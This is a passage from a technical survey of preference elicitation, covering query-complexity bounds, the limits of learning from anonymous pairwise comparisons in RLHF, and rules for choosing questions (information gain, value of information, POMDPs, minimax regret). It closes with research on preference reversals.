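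Zilberstein, Anagnostides and colleagues (2026), in *Preference Elicitation for Policy Optimization and Application to Aligning Heart Transplantation*, use the same construction to show that just finding the best decision can be this hard. Their outcomes have d attributes, and they assume only that utilities are monotone, meaning that more of an attribute never makes a person worse off. The task is to find the outcome with the highest total utility for two people. Any procedure that finds it exactly, with a probability of at least two thirds for every pair of monotone utilities, must collect 2^Ω(d) bits in the worst case, a number that grows at least exponentially with d.

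The proof fixes the overall size of an outcome, so more of one attribute means less of another. It then considers the outcomes that have equal amounts of half the attributes and none of the rest. None of these is at least as good as another on every attribute, so each person may give any collection of them a utility of 1 and every other outcome a utility of 0. The best total utility is 2 if the two people's collections overlap and at most 1 if they don't. Finding the best outcome therefore reveals whether two hidden collections overlap, and earlier work had shown that this takes a number of bits proportional to the number of outcomes the collections can include. With 20 attributes, there are again 184,756 such outcomes.

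The result requires two people, because one person could name an outcome they like in about 18 bits. It also relies on utilities that jump from 0 to 1, which few real preferences do. Still, it explains why researchers must assume more than that people like more of a good thing if they want to keep the number of questions manageable.

### Learning a linear utility

A linear utility is much easier to learn because d weights determine it. With the weights from the first section, 0.01 per dollar and 0.4 per hour, the traveler would pay up to $40 to save an hour. Suppose the assistant knows only that this figure is between $0 and $100. It can ask whether the traveler would pay $50, then $25, then $37.50, halving the range each time. After five answers, it knows the figure is between $37.50 and about $40.63.

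Only the ratios between weights affect choices, so d attributes require d − 1 such searches. This suggests a total on the order of d·log(1/ε) questions, where ε is the allowed error. Zilberstein and colleagues prove that no method can improve on this rate in the worst case. Their theorem assumes that the weights are nonnegative and sum to 1, and that people answer pairwise comparisons without error but may say "too close to call". It applies to methods guaranteed to estimate the utility of every outcome to within ε, whatever the true weights are.

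The proof of the lower bound uses a packing argument. It starts with the largest possible set of weight vectors (complete lists of the d weights) in which any two disagree by more than 2ε about the utility of some outcome. No estimate can be within ε of two of these vectors, so the method has to return a different estimate for each. Because the weights sum to 1, only d − 1 can vary freely, and the set contains at least c(1/ε)^(d−1) vectors for some constant c. Q questions with three possible answers each can produce at most 3^Q answer sequences. If there are fewer sequences than vectors, two vectors lead to the same answers and hence to the same estimate, which is wrong for at least one of them.

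For six attributes and an error of 0.05, d·log₂(1/ε) is 6 × 4.32, or about 26. The argument itself gives a somewhat lower count. It uses (1/ε)⁵, or 3.2 million, vectors, and telling them apart takes 22 yes/no answers, or 14 if "too close to call" is allowed. All these figures leave out the constant c, which is small here. A rough volume calculation guarantees only about 70 vectors, enough to require four three-way answers. The bound is therefore more useful for seeing how the number of questions grows. Doubling the number of attributes roughly doubles the bound, and halving the error adds about one question per attribute.

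Existing algorithms have very different guarantees. In the table, O(·) denotes an upper bound on growth, ignoring constants, and the third column evaluates each formula using base-2 logarithms. Zilberstein and colleagues ran the simulations with six attributes, 20 randomly drawn weight vectors and error-free answers.

| Algorithm | Guaranteed number of questions | Formula at d = 6, ε = 0.05 | Questions in simulation |
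|---|---|---|---|
| Attribute-wise binary search | O(d log(d/ε)) | 41 | About as many as the hybrid |
| Iterative sieving | O(d² log²(1/ε) log(d log(1/ε))), on average | About 3,200 | Over 100 at small ε |
| Cutting planes | None in advance | – | Up to about 50 |
| Hybrid of cutting planes and sieving | As for sieving, plus a fixed number | About 3,200, plus that number | Fewer than cutting planes |
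| Random pairs | None | – | Unfinished after 250 |

A cutting-plane method discards all the weights that conflict with an answer. Sieving keeps a long list of candidate outcomes, has the person rank a random sample of them and removes every candidate that the ranking rules out as the best. Cutting planes are fast but can stall, while sieving is slow but certain to finish, so Zilberstein and colleagues' hybrid starts with cutting planes and ends with sieving. It needed roughly 40 questions per person in their study of heart-transplant priorities.

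Attribute-wise binary search, which Ge, Juba and Vorobeychik published in 2024, has the best guarantee and comes close to the lower bound. But its accuracy fell the most when the simulated answers contained errors, probably because one wrong answer makes a binary search discard the half of the range that contains the true value. In those simulations, the hybrid's estimates had 30 percent less error than binary search's.

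### Finding a decision without learning the preference

An assistant that only has to book one trip needs fewer questions, because finding the best of twenty flights takes 19 comparisons, while ranking them all takes at least 62. If the traveler cares only about price and duration, and one flight is both the cheapest and the fastest, the assistant doesn't need to ask for any comparisons.

The assistant has then learned nothing about what an hour is worth to the traveler, which it may need to know for the next trip. Zilberstein and colleagues make this point about methods that stop once the worst possible regret is low, since low regret on one set of options does not generally carry over to another. They wanted utilities that would remain useful as the available transplant policies changed, so they accepted the extra work of learning the weights.

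In *Learning Unanimously Acceptable Lotteries via Queries*, Choo, Goldberg and Teh (2026) look for a good option without reconstructing the whole preference, an idea they trace to a 2004 paper by Blum and colleagues. They apply it to groups whose members each have a minimum standard. In an example adapted from theirs, three friends have to agree on how to pick a destination.

| Friend | Lisbon | Oslo | Rome | Minimum acceptable |
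|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ana | 1.0 | 0.6 | 0.2 | 0.6 |
| Ben | 0.2 | 1.0 | 0.5 | 0.7 |
| Cleo | 0.2 | 0.2 | 1.0 | 0.3 |

Every city falls below someone's minimum. But a lottery with a 25 percent chance of Lisbon, 60 percent of Oslo and 15 percent of Rome gives Ana an expected utility of 0.64, Ben 0.725 and Cleo 0.32, so all three accept it.

The algorithm has no access to the numbers in the table. It can only propose a lottery to one person at a time and get a yes or no answer. Finding out exactly which lotteries over m options a person accepts takes on the order of m·log(1/ε) questions, where all utilities and minimums are multiples of ε. Choo and colleagues avoid doing this for everyone by working out a person's full requirements only if that person rejects a proposed lottery. With few options, a small number of demanding people determine which lotteries are possible. A randomized version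 therefore learns the requirements of at most about m³·log n out of n people on average. For three options and a million people, that is a few hundred people, ignoring constant factors.

Everyone else still has to say whether they accept the proposals, and Choo and colleagues prove that the number of questions must grow in proportion to n in the worst case. Their results also assume that people value lotteries at their expected utility and always answer correctly. The requirement of unanimity matters too, because finding the lottery that the largest number of people accept is NP-hard, so no known algorithm solves it efficiently in general, even when everyone's utilities are known.

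Springham and colleagues similarly reduce the number of questions needed to elect a committee. The committee must represent groups in proportion to their size, meaning that if a large enough group agrees on an unelected candidate, its members must between them approve a fair number of those elected. The expected number of questions per voter depends on the committee's size and the number of separate blocs of voters, but no longer on the number of candidates.

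Shah and Yu compare the number of questions an algorithm asks with the smallest number that someone who already knew every ranking would need to prove the result. The algorithm can ask any voter to name their next favorite option, and must continue until the winner is certain. For plurality voting, where the option with the most first places wins, the worst-case ratio is 2. An algorithm that asks all n voters for their favorite uses n questions, and no proof can use fewer than n/2, because the remaining voters could otherwise all favor another option.

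The order of questioning matters more under the Borda count, where each voter gives an option one point for every option they rank below it. Suppose 101 voters rank 20 options. Fifty put A first and B second, fifty put B first and A second, and the last voter puts A second to last and B last. A wins by one point. An algorithm that asks everyone for their first choice, then everyone for their second, and so on, needs 1,919 questions to determine the winner. But after the first two rounds, only A and B can still win, and 100 voters have already ranked both. Questioning only the remaining voter from then on brings the total to about 220.

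Shah and Yu prove that the best possible worst-case ratio for the Borda count is at least 3 and at most on the order of √m for m options. For any rule that always elects an option that beats every other by majority vote, this ratio grows in proportion to m. But on thousands of real sets of rankings, their algorithm that stops questioning voters who have nothing relevant left to reveal typically had a median ratio close to 2.

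### A few answers each from many people

Developers of language models usually face the opposite situation. They have a very large number of comparisons but only a few from each person, and the dataset often does not record who gave which answer. From such data, developers can estimate what share of people prefer one response to another for each pair, and with enough answers they can make this estimate as precise as they like.

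The pairwise shares limit what the population can be like. If only 30 percent of people prefer response A to response B, at most 30 percent can have A as their favorite. But the shares do not determine the population. Suppose half of the people rank three responses A, B, C and the other half C, B, A. Every pair then splits evenly. Every pair also splits evenly if half rank them B, A, C and the other half C, A, B, although A is now nobody's favorite and B is the favorite of half the people. *Beyond RLHF and NLHF* (Kim, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) shows that for this reason no method can recover the sizes of such groups exactly from pairwise data, though it can work out the range of sizes that fit.

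Strength of preference is harder still to recover. In the Bradley–Terry model, how often one person picks A over B shows how far apart the utilities of A and B are for that person. But when each answer comes from a different person, the frequency depends on both strength of preference and disagreement between people. Suppose 58.5 percent of people choose A over B. This would happen if A's utility were higher by 0.34 for everyone. It would also happen if A's utility were higher by 1 for 80 percent of people and B's were higher by 10 for the other 20 percent, but then B would be better on average, by 1.2.

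Shirali, Nasr-Esfahany and colleagues (2025) prove in *Direct Alignment with Heterogeneous Preferences* that no amount of anonymous comparison data reveals which option has the highest average utility. The result holds if there are at least two options and two types of people, and the chance of an answer varies continuously with the difference in utility.

Standard training recovers a version of the Borda count, which ranks each response by how often it wins against a randomly drawn alternative. Shirali and colleagues give an example with three equally common types of reader. One strongly prefers long summaries, one strongly prefers short ones, and one slightly prefers medium length. Long and short summaries each have an average utility of 1.33, compared with 1 for medium, but medium summaries rank first because they win 50.3 percent of their comparisons with either alternative.

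The ranking can also depend on which alternatives the developers sample. Shirali and colleagues estimated utilities for different political groups from 1,519 questions in Pew Research Center surveys and calculated the Borda rankings of the possible answers. Sampling some answers more often could change the ranking for 306 questions and the top answer for 136. Collecting more comparisons in the same proportions would not have prevented these changes.

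### How much average satisfaction can be lost

Gölz, Haghtalab and Yang (2025), in *Distortion of AI Alignment*, calculate how harmful this loss of information can be. They define a method's distortion as the highest achievable average utility divided by the average utility the method delivers, in the worst case over all populations. A distortion of 2 means that people may get, on average, only half the utility they could have had.

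In the model, each person has a utility between 0 and 1 for each of a finite number of responses. People compare pairs of responses and choose according to the Bradley–Terry model, with their utilities multiplied by a common factor β that sets how strongly their choices depend on differences in utility. The pairs are random, every response has some chance of appearing, and the number of people is unlimited, so none of the loss comes from a shortage of data.

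If each person answers one comparison and there are many possible responses, no method can guarantee a distortion below

(β/2) × (1 + e^(−β)) / (1 − e^(−β))

To see why, suppose β is 5. Twenty percent of people value response A at 1 and everything else at 0, while 80 percent value A at 0 and everything else at 0.1. A's average utility is 0.2, and that of every other response is 0.08. But every response, including A, wins almost exactly half of its comparisons, so a method that uses only the answers can do no better than guess. A utility difference of 0.1 raises the chance of choosing the better option from 50 to 62 percent, while a difference ten times as large raises it only to 99 percent. The minority's preference is therefore ten times as strong but counts only about four times as much per person. This problem would disappear if the chance of an answer rose in a straight line with the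 difference in utility.

The same lower bound applies when each person answers two or more comparisons, but only to methods that rarely choose a response that loses to every other response by majority vote. A more elaborate method might identify A by using how each person's answers relate to one another.

Without other constraints, the distortion of standard training is at most the square of the lower bound.

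| β | Chance of choosing an option worth 1 over one worth 0 | Lowest distortion any method can guarantee | Upper bound for standard training |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 73% | 1.08 | 1.17 |
| 5 | 99.3% | 2.53 | 6.42 |
| 10 | 99.995% | 5.00 | 25.0 |

The loss grows as people answer more reliably. A person who nearly always picks the better option does so whether it is slightly better or far better, so the answer carries almost no information about how much better it is. Standard training is also strictly worse than the best possible method for three or more responses, and for large β its distortion is at least about twice the minimum.

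In practice, developers also limit how far training can move a model from its starting point, which can make the distortion much worse. Gölz and colleagues construct a case with three responses in which nearly all the comparisons involve a popular response C, but this limit prevents the model from using C. It has to choose between A and B, which people rarely compared with each other. A small minority loves B, so B beats C slightly more often than A does, although A is far better on average. Standard training picks B, and its distortion grows exponentially with β. If the two responses in a pair are not drawn independently, no function of β bounds the distortion.

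An alternative, Nash learning from human feedback, looks for a mixture of responses that no other permitted mixture would beat in a vote. Gölz and colleagues prove that it achieves the lowest possible distortion for every population, every way of sampling pairs and every limit on movement. All these results describe worst cases, so they do not show how much satisfaction today's language models lose. It is also still unknown how badly standard training can do when the compared responses come from the starting model, because the construction with C needs the compared responses to differ greatly from that model's.

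### When one or two answers per person are enough

Ge, Halpern and colleagues (2026) prove in *Linear Social Choice with Few Queries* that a single comparison from each of many people is enough to find the option with the highest average utility. They assume that utilities are linear in the options' attributes and that the researcher can ask about any combination of differences between two options. Multiplying each combination by the share of people who favor it and averaging the results gives a multiple of the population's average weights on the attributes.

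This does not contradict Shirali and colleagues, because Ge and colleagues also scale everyone's weights to the same overall length. Someone who cares ten times as much as others about everything then counts the same as anyone else. This scaling amounts to assuming that everyone cares equally strongly overall, which the answers do not establish.

Even with these assumptions, collecting one comparison from each person does not show how much people disagree. Suppose half of a population has certain weights and the other half has exactly the opposite ones. Every comparison splits evenly, whatever the weights are, so the data cannot distinguish options that delight half the people and upset the rest from options that leave everyone indifferent. Ge and colleagues prove that two comparisons per person are enough to identify the entire distribution of weights. One is enough if people also report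 whether their preference is stronger than a set threshold, and almost any threshold works. The two-comparison method works only if the researcher knows which answers came from the same person, which training datasets often do not record.

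## How to choose the next question and when to stop

An assistant that can ask only a few questions can use adaptive questioning to choose them. After each answer, it updates its view of what the traveler may want, scores the possible next questions, and asks the highest-scoring one. The main selection rules differ in how they score questions.

### Halving the possibilities

The simplest rule is to ask the question that comes closest to ruling out half of the remaining possibilities. With a linear utility, a possibility is a list of weights w, and a traveler who chooses option A over option B reveals that

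w · (x_A − x_B) > 0

where x_A and x_B list the two options' attributes. If a traveler pays $150 more for a direct flight that saves six hours, an hour is worth more than $25 to them. In the previous section's search between $0 and $100, this answer would rule out only a quarter of the range. With a price difference of $300, either answer would rule out half.

With more attributes, the remaining weights form a many-sided solid, and each answer cuts a piece off it. Cutting-plane methods, which marketing researchers call polyhedral methods, look for a pair of options whose dividing plane passes close to the solid's center. In *Adaptive Preference Elicitation in Preference Robust CPT-Based Shortfall*, Zhang, Delage and Xu (2026) extend the idea to people who treat losses differently from gains and misjudge probabilities. They approximate each curve that describes such a person with short straight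 pieces, so that answers still cut the set of possibilities along planes.

This rule needs no probabilities, only a starting range and correct answers. Because people make mistakes, robotics researchers often use a softer version called volume removal, in which an answer makes some weights less likely without excluding them. If P(A) and P(B) are the predicted chances of the two answers, averaged over all the weights still under consideration, a question's score is

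1 − P(A)² − P(B)²

Answer A occurs with probability P(A) and removes a share 1 − P(A) of the total probability, so it contributes P(A)(1 − P(A)) to the score. Adding the corresponding term for B gives the formula. The score is highest, at 0.5, when the two answers are equally likely.

### Why some rules ask about near-identical options

Bıyık, Palan and colleagues (2019), in *Asking Easy Questions*, proved that volume removal gives its highest score to a question with two identical options. Everyone picks each option half the time, so P(A) and the score are both 0.5, although the answer reveals nothing. The method works in practice only because the search for the best question usually gets stuck on a different question.

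Even when the options differ, they may be too similar to tell apart. In an example from Bıyık and colleagues, a robot must learn how fast a person wants it to reach for a plate, and every speed from 0 to 10 meters per second is equally likely. Volume removal may lead the robot to ask whether the person prefers 4.9 or 5.1. *Learning Preferences for Interactive Autonomy* (2022) attributes this to considering only how uncertain the robot is about the answer, not how uncertain the person is.

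Information gain takes both into account. It is the expected fall in uncertainty about the person's preferences, measured in bits:

information gain = H(answer) − average over w of H(answer given w)

Here H is the entropy of a yes/no answer, −p log₂ p − (1 − p) log₂(1 − p), which is 1 bit when p is 0.5 and 0 when the answer is certain. The first term is high when the robot cannot predict the answer. The second term is high when people would hesitate even if they knew exactly what they wanted.

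Suppose a person's utility falls by 1 for each meter per second between the robot's speed and their ideal, and their answers follow the Bradley–Terry model. Someone whose ideal speed is 2 then picks 4.9 over 5.1 only 55 percent of the time. This question yields about 0.007 bits of information. Asking about 2.5 and 7.5 yields about 0.74 bits, about a hundred times as much, only because that question is easier to answer. If people never made mistakes, both questions would yield exactly 1 bit, because both separate people with an ideal below 5 from those with an ideal above 5.

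Bıyık and colleagues simulated 100 random reward functions for each of four robot tasks. In every task, choosing questions by information gain led to faster learning than choosing them by volume removal. *Learning Reward Functions from Diverse Sources of Human Feedback* (2020) reports the same advantage. Letting people answer "about equal" improved volume removal, because questions with identical options no longer scored highest, but information gain still did better.

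Calculating information gain exactly can be slow, so *Machine Learning from Human Preferences* teaches a quicker score for linear utilities:

log(1 + p(1 − p) xᵀΣx)

Here p is the predicted chance of choosing A, x is the difference between the options' attributes, and Σ describes the remaining uncertainty about the weights. The factor p(1 − p) is largest when the two choices are equally likely, and xᵀΣx is larger when the options differ on attributes whose weights are still uncertain. If the options are identical, x is zero, so the score is zero.

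All these scores require a response model and starting probabilities for the person's preferences. They also give all uncertainty equal weight, whether or not it affects the decision.

### What an answer is worth

Suppose an assistant has to choose between an overnight flight and a daytime flight, and can ask the traveler whether they want a checked bag included in the fare. Travelers split 50/50 on this, so the answer provides one bit of information. But every available fare includes a bag, so the answer cannot change the booking and has no value for this decision.

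The second question is whether travelers mind flying overnight. Three quarters do not, so the answer provides only 0.81 bits of information, but the two groups value the flights very differently.

| Traveler | Share | Value of A (overnight) | Value of B (daytime) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Doesn't mind flying overnight | 75% | 10 | 6 |
| Minds flying overnight | 25% | 0 | 8 |

If the assistant decides now, the expected value is 0.75 × 10 + 0.25 × 0 = 7.5 for A and 0.75 × 6 + 0.25 × 8 = 6.5 for B, so it should book A. If it asks first, it can book A for the majority and B for the minority, which raises the expected value to 0.75 × 10 + 0.25 × 8 = 9.5. The question is therefore worth 9.5 − 7.5 = 2.0, but an assistant that maximized information gain would have asked about the bag instead.

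This difference is the value of information. For a question q with possible answers r and decisions d, it is

VOI(q) = Σ_r P(r) · max_d E[u(d) | r] − max_d E[u(d)]

The first term is the expected utility of the best decision after each answer, averaged over the possible answers, weighted by their probabilities. The second is the expected utility of the best decision now.

Wrong answers lower the value of a question. If 10 percent of travelers in each group answer wrongly, then 0.75 × 0.9 + 0.25 × 0.1 = 70 percent of all travelers say "I don't mind."

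| Answer | Chance of hearing it | Chance the traveler really doesn't mind | Best flight | Its expected value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "I don't mind" | 70% | 96.4% | A | 9.64 |
| "I mind" | 30% | 25% | B | 7.5 |

Asking now yields 0.7 × 9.64 + 0.3 × 7.5 = 9.0, so the question is worth 1.5. If 40 percent of travelers answer wrongly, the answer still carries about 0.02 bits of information, but the question is worth nothing because A is at least as good as B whatever the traveler says.

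Information gain is still useful when an assistant cannot foresee the decisions it will face. Some fares on the next trip may not include a bag, and then the answer to the first question would matter. Value of information could account for this only if the assistant could estimate how likely such a trip is and how much the bag would be worth.

*Making Rational Decisions using Adaptive Utility Elicitation* (Chajewska, Koller and Parr, 2000) applied the value of information to decisions about prenatal testing. The tests detect chromosomal abnormalities but raise the risk of miscarriage, so the best choice depends on how a woman weighs these outcomes. Chajewska and colleagues estimated the starting probabilities from 51 utility functions that earlier researchers had elicited from pregnant women. They used four fifths of these functions at a time for the estimate and simulated the questioning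 on the rest.

Each question compares one outcome with a gamble between the best and worst outcomes, like the flight gambles in the first section. The chance p of the best outcome can be any number between 0 and 1, so there are infinitely many possible questions. But an answer is useful only if it can change the recommendation. Chajewska and colleagues proved that, for each outcome, the most valuable p is always one at which two strategies are equally good, which leaves a short list to check. These questions also tended to be easy to answer, because p was usually far from the value at which the woman would be indifferent.

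The model had 108 outcomes, but the method asked only 2.3 to 3.9 questions on average, depending on the mother's age. On a scale from 0 to 1, the recommended strategy's utility was 0.01 to 0.04 below that of the best strategy. With a stricter stopping threshold, the method asked 5.9 to 9.0 questions on average, and the difference in utility fell to 0.015 or less.

### When to stop

If the assistant decides now, it expects V, the value of its best current decision. If it asks question q and then decides, it expects V + VOI(q) − c(q), where c(q) is what the question costs the traveler in time and annoyance. Asking is therefore better exactly when

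VOI(q) > c(q)

The assistant should ask the question whose value most exceeds the utility lost by asking it, and stop when no question's value exceeds that loss. The loss has to be in the same units as the utility of the decision. In the flight example, if asking a question reduces utility by 0.2, the assistant should ask about overnight flights, since that question has a value of 1.5.

Whether the assistant should then check the answer depends on what the traveler said. This example assumes that a reworded question has the same error rate as the original, and that errors on the two are independent. After "I don't mind", a contradictory second answer would return the assistant to its original 75 percent, where A is still best, so the second question is worth 0 and the assistant should stop. After "I mind", a contradictory answer would make A the better choice again, so the second question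 is worth 0.3 and the assistant should ask it.

Acting first can also be better than asking. Nguyen-Hien, Teh and colleagues (2026), in *Rational Clarification by Assistive Agents via Value-of-Information Reasoning*, point out that users often correct an assistant without being asked. Suppose the assistant reserves flight A, and a traveler who minds flying overnight can switch to B, which lowers the payoff by k. Acting first yields 0.75 × 10 + 0.25 × (8 − k) = 9.5 − 0.25k, while asking a question that everyone answers correctly yields 9.5 − c. Acting first is better if k is less than 4c, because only one traveler in four needs to switch. This would not apply to a nonrefundable ticket.

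Chajewska and colleagues instead stop asking when the expected loss from deciding now falls below a threshold. They measure this loss against the decision the assistant would make if it knew the person's utilities perfectly. No series of questions can reduce the expected loss by more than this amount, so the assistant can safely stop if the burden of asking even one question outweighs it. In the flight example, the expected loss after "I don't mind" is 3.6 percent of 8, or 0.29.

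### Looking more than one question ahead

Suppose each question subtracts only 0.1 from the value of the booking. After "I don't mind", a second question on its own is still worth 0, so an assistant that looks only one question ahead stops. But two more answers that both contradict the first would lower the chance that the traveler doesn't mind from 96.4 to 25 percent, and B would become the better choice. The assistant could ask a second time, and a third time only if the second answer contradicts the first. This plan raises the booking's expected value by 0.19 and takes 1.13 more questions on average, which subtract 0.11, so it is worth following.

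Boutilier (2002), in *A POMDP Formulation of Preference Elicitation Problems*, gives a starker example, which we retell as a choice of trips. Six towns lie around a lake, and a traveler loves two neighboring towns, with the six neighboring pairs equally likely. A town the traveler loves is worth 0.95 on average, and any other town 0.05. The traveler can take one of six tours, each ending in one of two neighboring towns with equal probability, or go to a resort worth 0.75.

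Before any questions, the resort is clearly the best choice. If the assistant asks whether the traveler loves the first town and the answer is yes, two pairs are still possible, and the best tour is worth (0.95 + 0.5)/2 = 0.725, which is still less than the resort. If the answer is no, the best tour is worth only 0.5. The question has no value by itself, and neither does a question about any other town, so an assistant that looks one question ahead books the resort without asking anything. But two or three correct answers would always identify the pair and lead to a tour worth 0.95. With Boutilier's penalty of 0.02 per question, asking would subtract about 0.05 on average and gain 0.20.

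Boutilier's solution is to treat questioning as a partially observable Markov decision process, or POMDP, a standard model for planning when the planner cannot see the state of the world directly. The hidden state is the user's utility function. The assistant's belief b is a probability distribution over utility functions, and its possible actions are questions and final decisions. A question costs something and changes the belief, while a final decision ends the process. Leaving out a discount factor, the value of having belief b is

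V(b) = max { max_d E[u(d) | b], max_q [ Σ_r P(r | q, b) · V(b_r) − c(q) ] }

where b_r is the belief after answer r. The first term is the value of deciding now. The second is the value of asking the best question and then continuing as well as possible, which may mean asking more questions. The one-step rule comes from replacing V(b_r) with the value of deciding immediately after the answer. The full equation also contains the ideal stopping rule, which is to stop when the first term is at least as large as the second.

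The disadvantage is the amount of computation. With 50 possible yes/no questions, looking one step ahead means considering 100 combinations of question and answer, and looking three steps ahead means considering a million. Boutilier approximated V in advance. This took about 3.3 hours on a 2002 computer for a problem with four outcomes and, at the reported speed, would have taken about 38 hours for one with 20. Choosing each question then took a few hundredths of a second. But the approximation was crude, and the program often got stuck in loops or asked pointless questions.

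An assistant that uses ordinary language can ask an unlimited number of questions, so planning which ones to ask is still hard even with faster computers. Nguyen-Hien and colleagues call exact planning intractable and estimate the value of a question by looking only one step ahead, which they acknowledge is shortsighted.

Information gain seems to avoid the problem. Bıyık and colleagues subtract each question's cost from its information gain and prove that it is optimal to stop as soon as no question's gain exceeds its cost. Their proof relies on the fact that several answers together carry at most the sum of the information each would carry alone, so if no single question gains more than it costs, no list of questions can either.

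However, the proof assumes a list fixed in advance, and the result can fail when the second question depends on the first answer. Suppose a traveler cares about either seats or meals, with equal probability, and has one of two equally likely preferences on that topic. If travelers name the wrong topic 10 percent of the time, asking which one matters yields 0.53 bits. Asking "Aisle or window?" first yields 0.5 bits, because those who care only about meals answer at random. If a question must yield at least 0.6 bits to justify asking it, neither is worth asking alone. But once the traveler has named a topic, a question about it yields 0.9 bits. Together, the two questions yield 1.43 bits, more than the 1.2 needed to justify both.

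Measuring a question's benefit in bits also leaves open how many bits a minute of someone's time is worth. Bıyık and colleagues used simulations to set this rate so that the questions stopped around when learning leveled off.

### Limiting the worst loss

A method that does well on average can still do badly in individual cases. In the tests by Chajewska and colleagues, the average loss with the looser threshold was at most 0.04, but the largest was 0.28. In *Constraint-based Optimization and Utility Elicitation using the Minimax Decision Criterion*, Boutilier, Patrascu and colleagues (2006) argue that a good average is little comfort to someone who receives a bad recommendation. They report that companies using such tools for purchasing have objected to assurances that were only probabilistic.

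The alternative is minimax regret, which uses a set C of possible utility functions and no probabilities. The maximum regret of a decision d is the most the user could lose by taking it instead of the best decision for them:

MR(d) = max over u in C of [ max_d′ u(d′) − u(d) ]

Under minimax regret, the assistant recommends the decision with the smallest maximum regret and asks the question that most reduces that maximum. In the flight example, choosing A could lead to a regret of 8 if the traveler minds flying overnight, and choosing B could lead to a regret of 4 if they don't. The assistant therefore recommends B, although A is better on average.

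B would remain the recommendation even if only 1 percent of travelers minded flying overnight, although A would then be worth 9.9 on average and B about 6. Critics therefore consider the criterion too cautious. They also object that adding an option that nobody chooses can change the recommendation. Suppose a third flight, C, is worth 15 to travelers who don't mind flying overnight and −2 to those who do. The maximum regrets are then 8 for A, 9 for B and 10 for C, so the recommendation changes from B to A.

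Boutilier and colleagues reply that reliable probabilities for people's utilities are often hard to obtain, while upper and lower limits are easier. They also argue that caution matters less when the assistant can ask questions, since a few answers can make the maximum regret very small. *Regret-based Reward Elicitation for Markov Decision Processes* (Regan and Boutilier, 2009) extends the approach to a series of decisions.

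Minimax regret can be a poor guide to the next question, though. Suppose exactly one of ten hotels is worth 1 to a traveler and the others are worth 0, but the assistant doesn't know which is which. Any choice has a maximum regret of 1. Asking whether the right hotel is among the first five would rule out half the possibilities, but the maximum regret would still be 1 after either answer. Asking about a single hotel reduces it only if the answer is yes. If the assistant scores each question by how much the less helpful answer would reduce maximum regret, every question scores 0 and the assistant stops without asking anything.

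Wang and Boutilier's *Incremental Utility Elicitation with the Minimax Regret Decision Criterion* compared ways of choosing questions in simulated bidding for three goods. Scoring each question by the answer that would reduce maximum regret less stalled after at most five questions, with an average maximum regret of 0.8 on a scale from 0 to 1. Averaging the improvement from both answers also stalled, because it could favor a question whose answer the assistant already knew. The best method, which weighted the improvement from each answer by that answer's probability, reduced average maximum regret to below 0.1 within 20 questions. The actual loss was usually much smaller than the maximum regret.

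This method needs probabilities only to choose the questions. If they are wrong, the assistant may ask more questions than necessary, but its limit on the user's loss remains valid. In the hotel example, it would still ask about one hotel at a time and might need nine questions, whereas repeated halving would take at most four.

Boutilier and colleagues also offer a rule that finds the utility with the widest remaining range and asks whether it is above the midpoint of that range. With n unknown utilities, this rule is guaranteed to reduce the maximum regret to ε in at most n·log₂(m/ε) questions, where m is the initial total uncertainty. Their model of house buying has 160 unknown utilities, so reducing the uncertainty to an eighth could take 480 questions. A second rule asks only about utilities that affect the current recommendation or the alternative that would cause the most regret, and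 it needed far fewer questions in their simulations.

### How a careful questioner becomes confidently wrong

All these rules rely on the response model both to choose questions and to interpret the answers. Suppose the assistant believes that 10 percent of travelers answer the overnight question wrongly, but the true figure is 45 percent. It expects asking to raise the value of the booking from 7.5 to 9.0. In fact, following the answers yields 9.5 − 5 × 0.45 = 7.25, so the assistant would have done better not to ask.

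Asking more questions can make an assistant more confident in a wrong conclusion. Suppose a traveler hates flying overnight but thinks "overnight" means a flight that lands before midnight. The assistant asks three versions of the question, and each time the traveler says they don't mind. If the assistant assumes a 10 percent error rate, each answer multiplies the odds that the traveler doesn't mind by 0.9/0.1 = 9. Three answers raise those odds from 3:1 to 2,187:1, or 99.95 percent. But all three answers come from the same misunderstanding, so the assistant should be no more than 96.4 percent sure, the probability after one answer. Its extra confidence makes it stop asking.

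Efficient questioning can also make a mistake harder to detect. Suppose an hour is worth $40 to a traveler, but they carelessly say they would pay $50 to save one. An assistant that halves the remaining range each time will next ask about $75, then $62.50, $56.25 and about $53. The traveler correctly says no each time, and the assistant concludes that the figure is between $50 and $53. None of these answers contradicts the first, because the assistant never asks about the range it has ruled out. Boutilier and colleagues note that their rules never ask a question that the user could answer inconsistently. A single wrong answer therefore makes their limit on the user's loss false, and later answers can't reveal the error. Questions chosen at random would be less efficient, but they would sometimes fall between $40 and $50, where the traveler's answer would contradict the first one.

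*Interactive Task Alignment as a POMDP* (Dai, He and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes assistants that are "confidently wrong" about what a user wants from those that are "honestly uncertain". The distinction matters because an uncertain assistant still has a reason to ask questions.

Bıyık and colleagues acknowledge that their method is only as good as its model of the person. They suggest also estimating features of the response model, such as how noisy the answers are. Repeating some questions provides evidence about the noise. If 10 percent of answers are wrong and the errors are independent, people will give the same answer twice 82 percent of the time. If 45 percent are wrong, they will do so about half the time. But repetition cannot reveal the error of the traveler who misunderstands "overnight", because that traveler gives the same wrong answer every time.

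## Whether people give the same answer twice

Repeating a question measures the noise in someone's answers only if every answer reflects the same preference. Many psychologists doubt that this is always the case. They think people often have no settled preference until asked, and then construct one that depends partly on the form of the question (a "constructed preference"). If they are right, more answers to one kind of question would make an assistant's estimate more precise, but another kind of question could produce an equally precise estimate that contradicts it.

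### Choosing, pricing and matching

In *Reversals of preference between bids and choices in gambling decisions*, Lichtenstein and Slovic (1971) gave people pairs of bets. In each pair, the P bet offered a higher chance of winning and the $ bet offered a larger prize. Participants chose a bet from each pair and later named a price for each bet separately. People who had chosen the P bet often put a higher price on the $ bet. This pattern, called preference reversal, conflicts with standard theories of choice, in which a person should both choose the bet they prefer and price it higher.

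Lichtenstein and Slovic suggest that people who price a bet start from the prize and adjust downward for the bet's other features, so the price depends mostly on the size of the prize. A choice between two bets provides no such starting point. *Attentional shifts and preference reversals*, an eye-tracking study, adds direct evidence that attention contributes to preference reversals.

In 1979, the economists David Grether and Charles Plott expected stronger incentives and stricter controls to remove or at least shrink preference reversals. The reversals persisted, and many later experiments have reproduced them. In *Do Preference Reversals Disappear When We Allow for Probabilistic Choice?*, Loomes and Pogrebna (2015) examined whether noisy answers could explain them.

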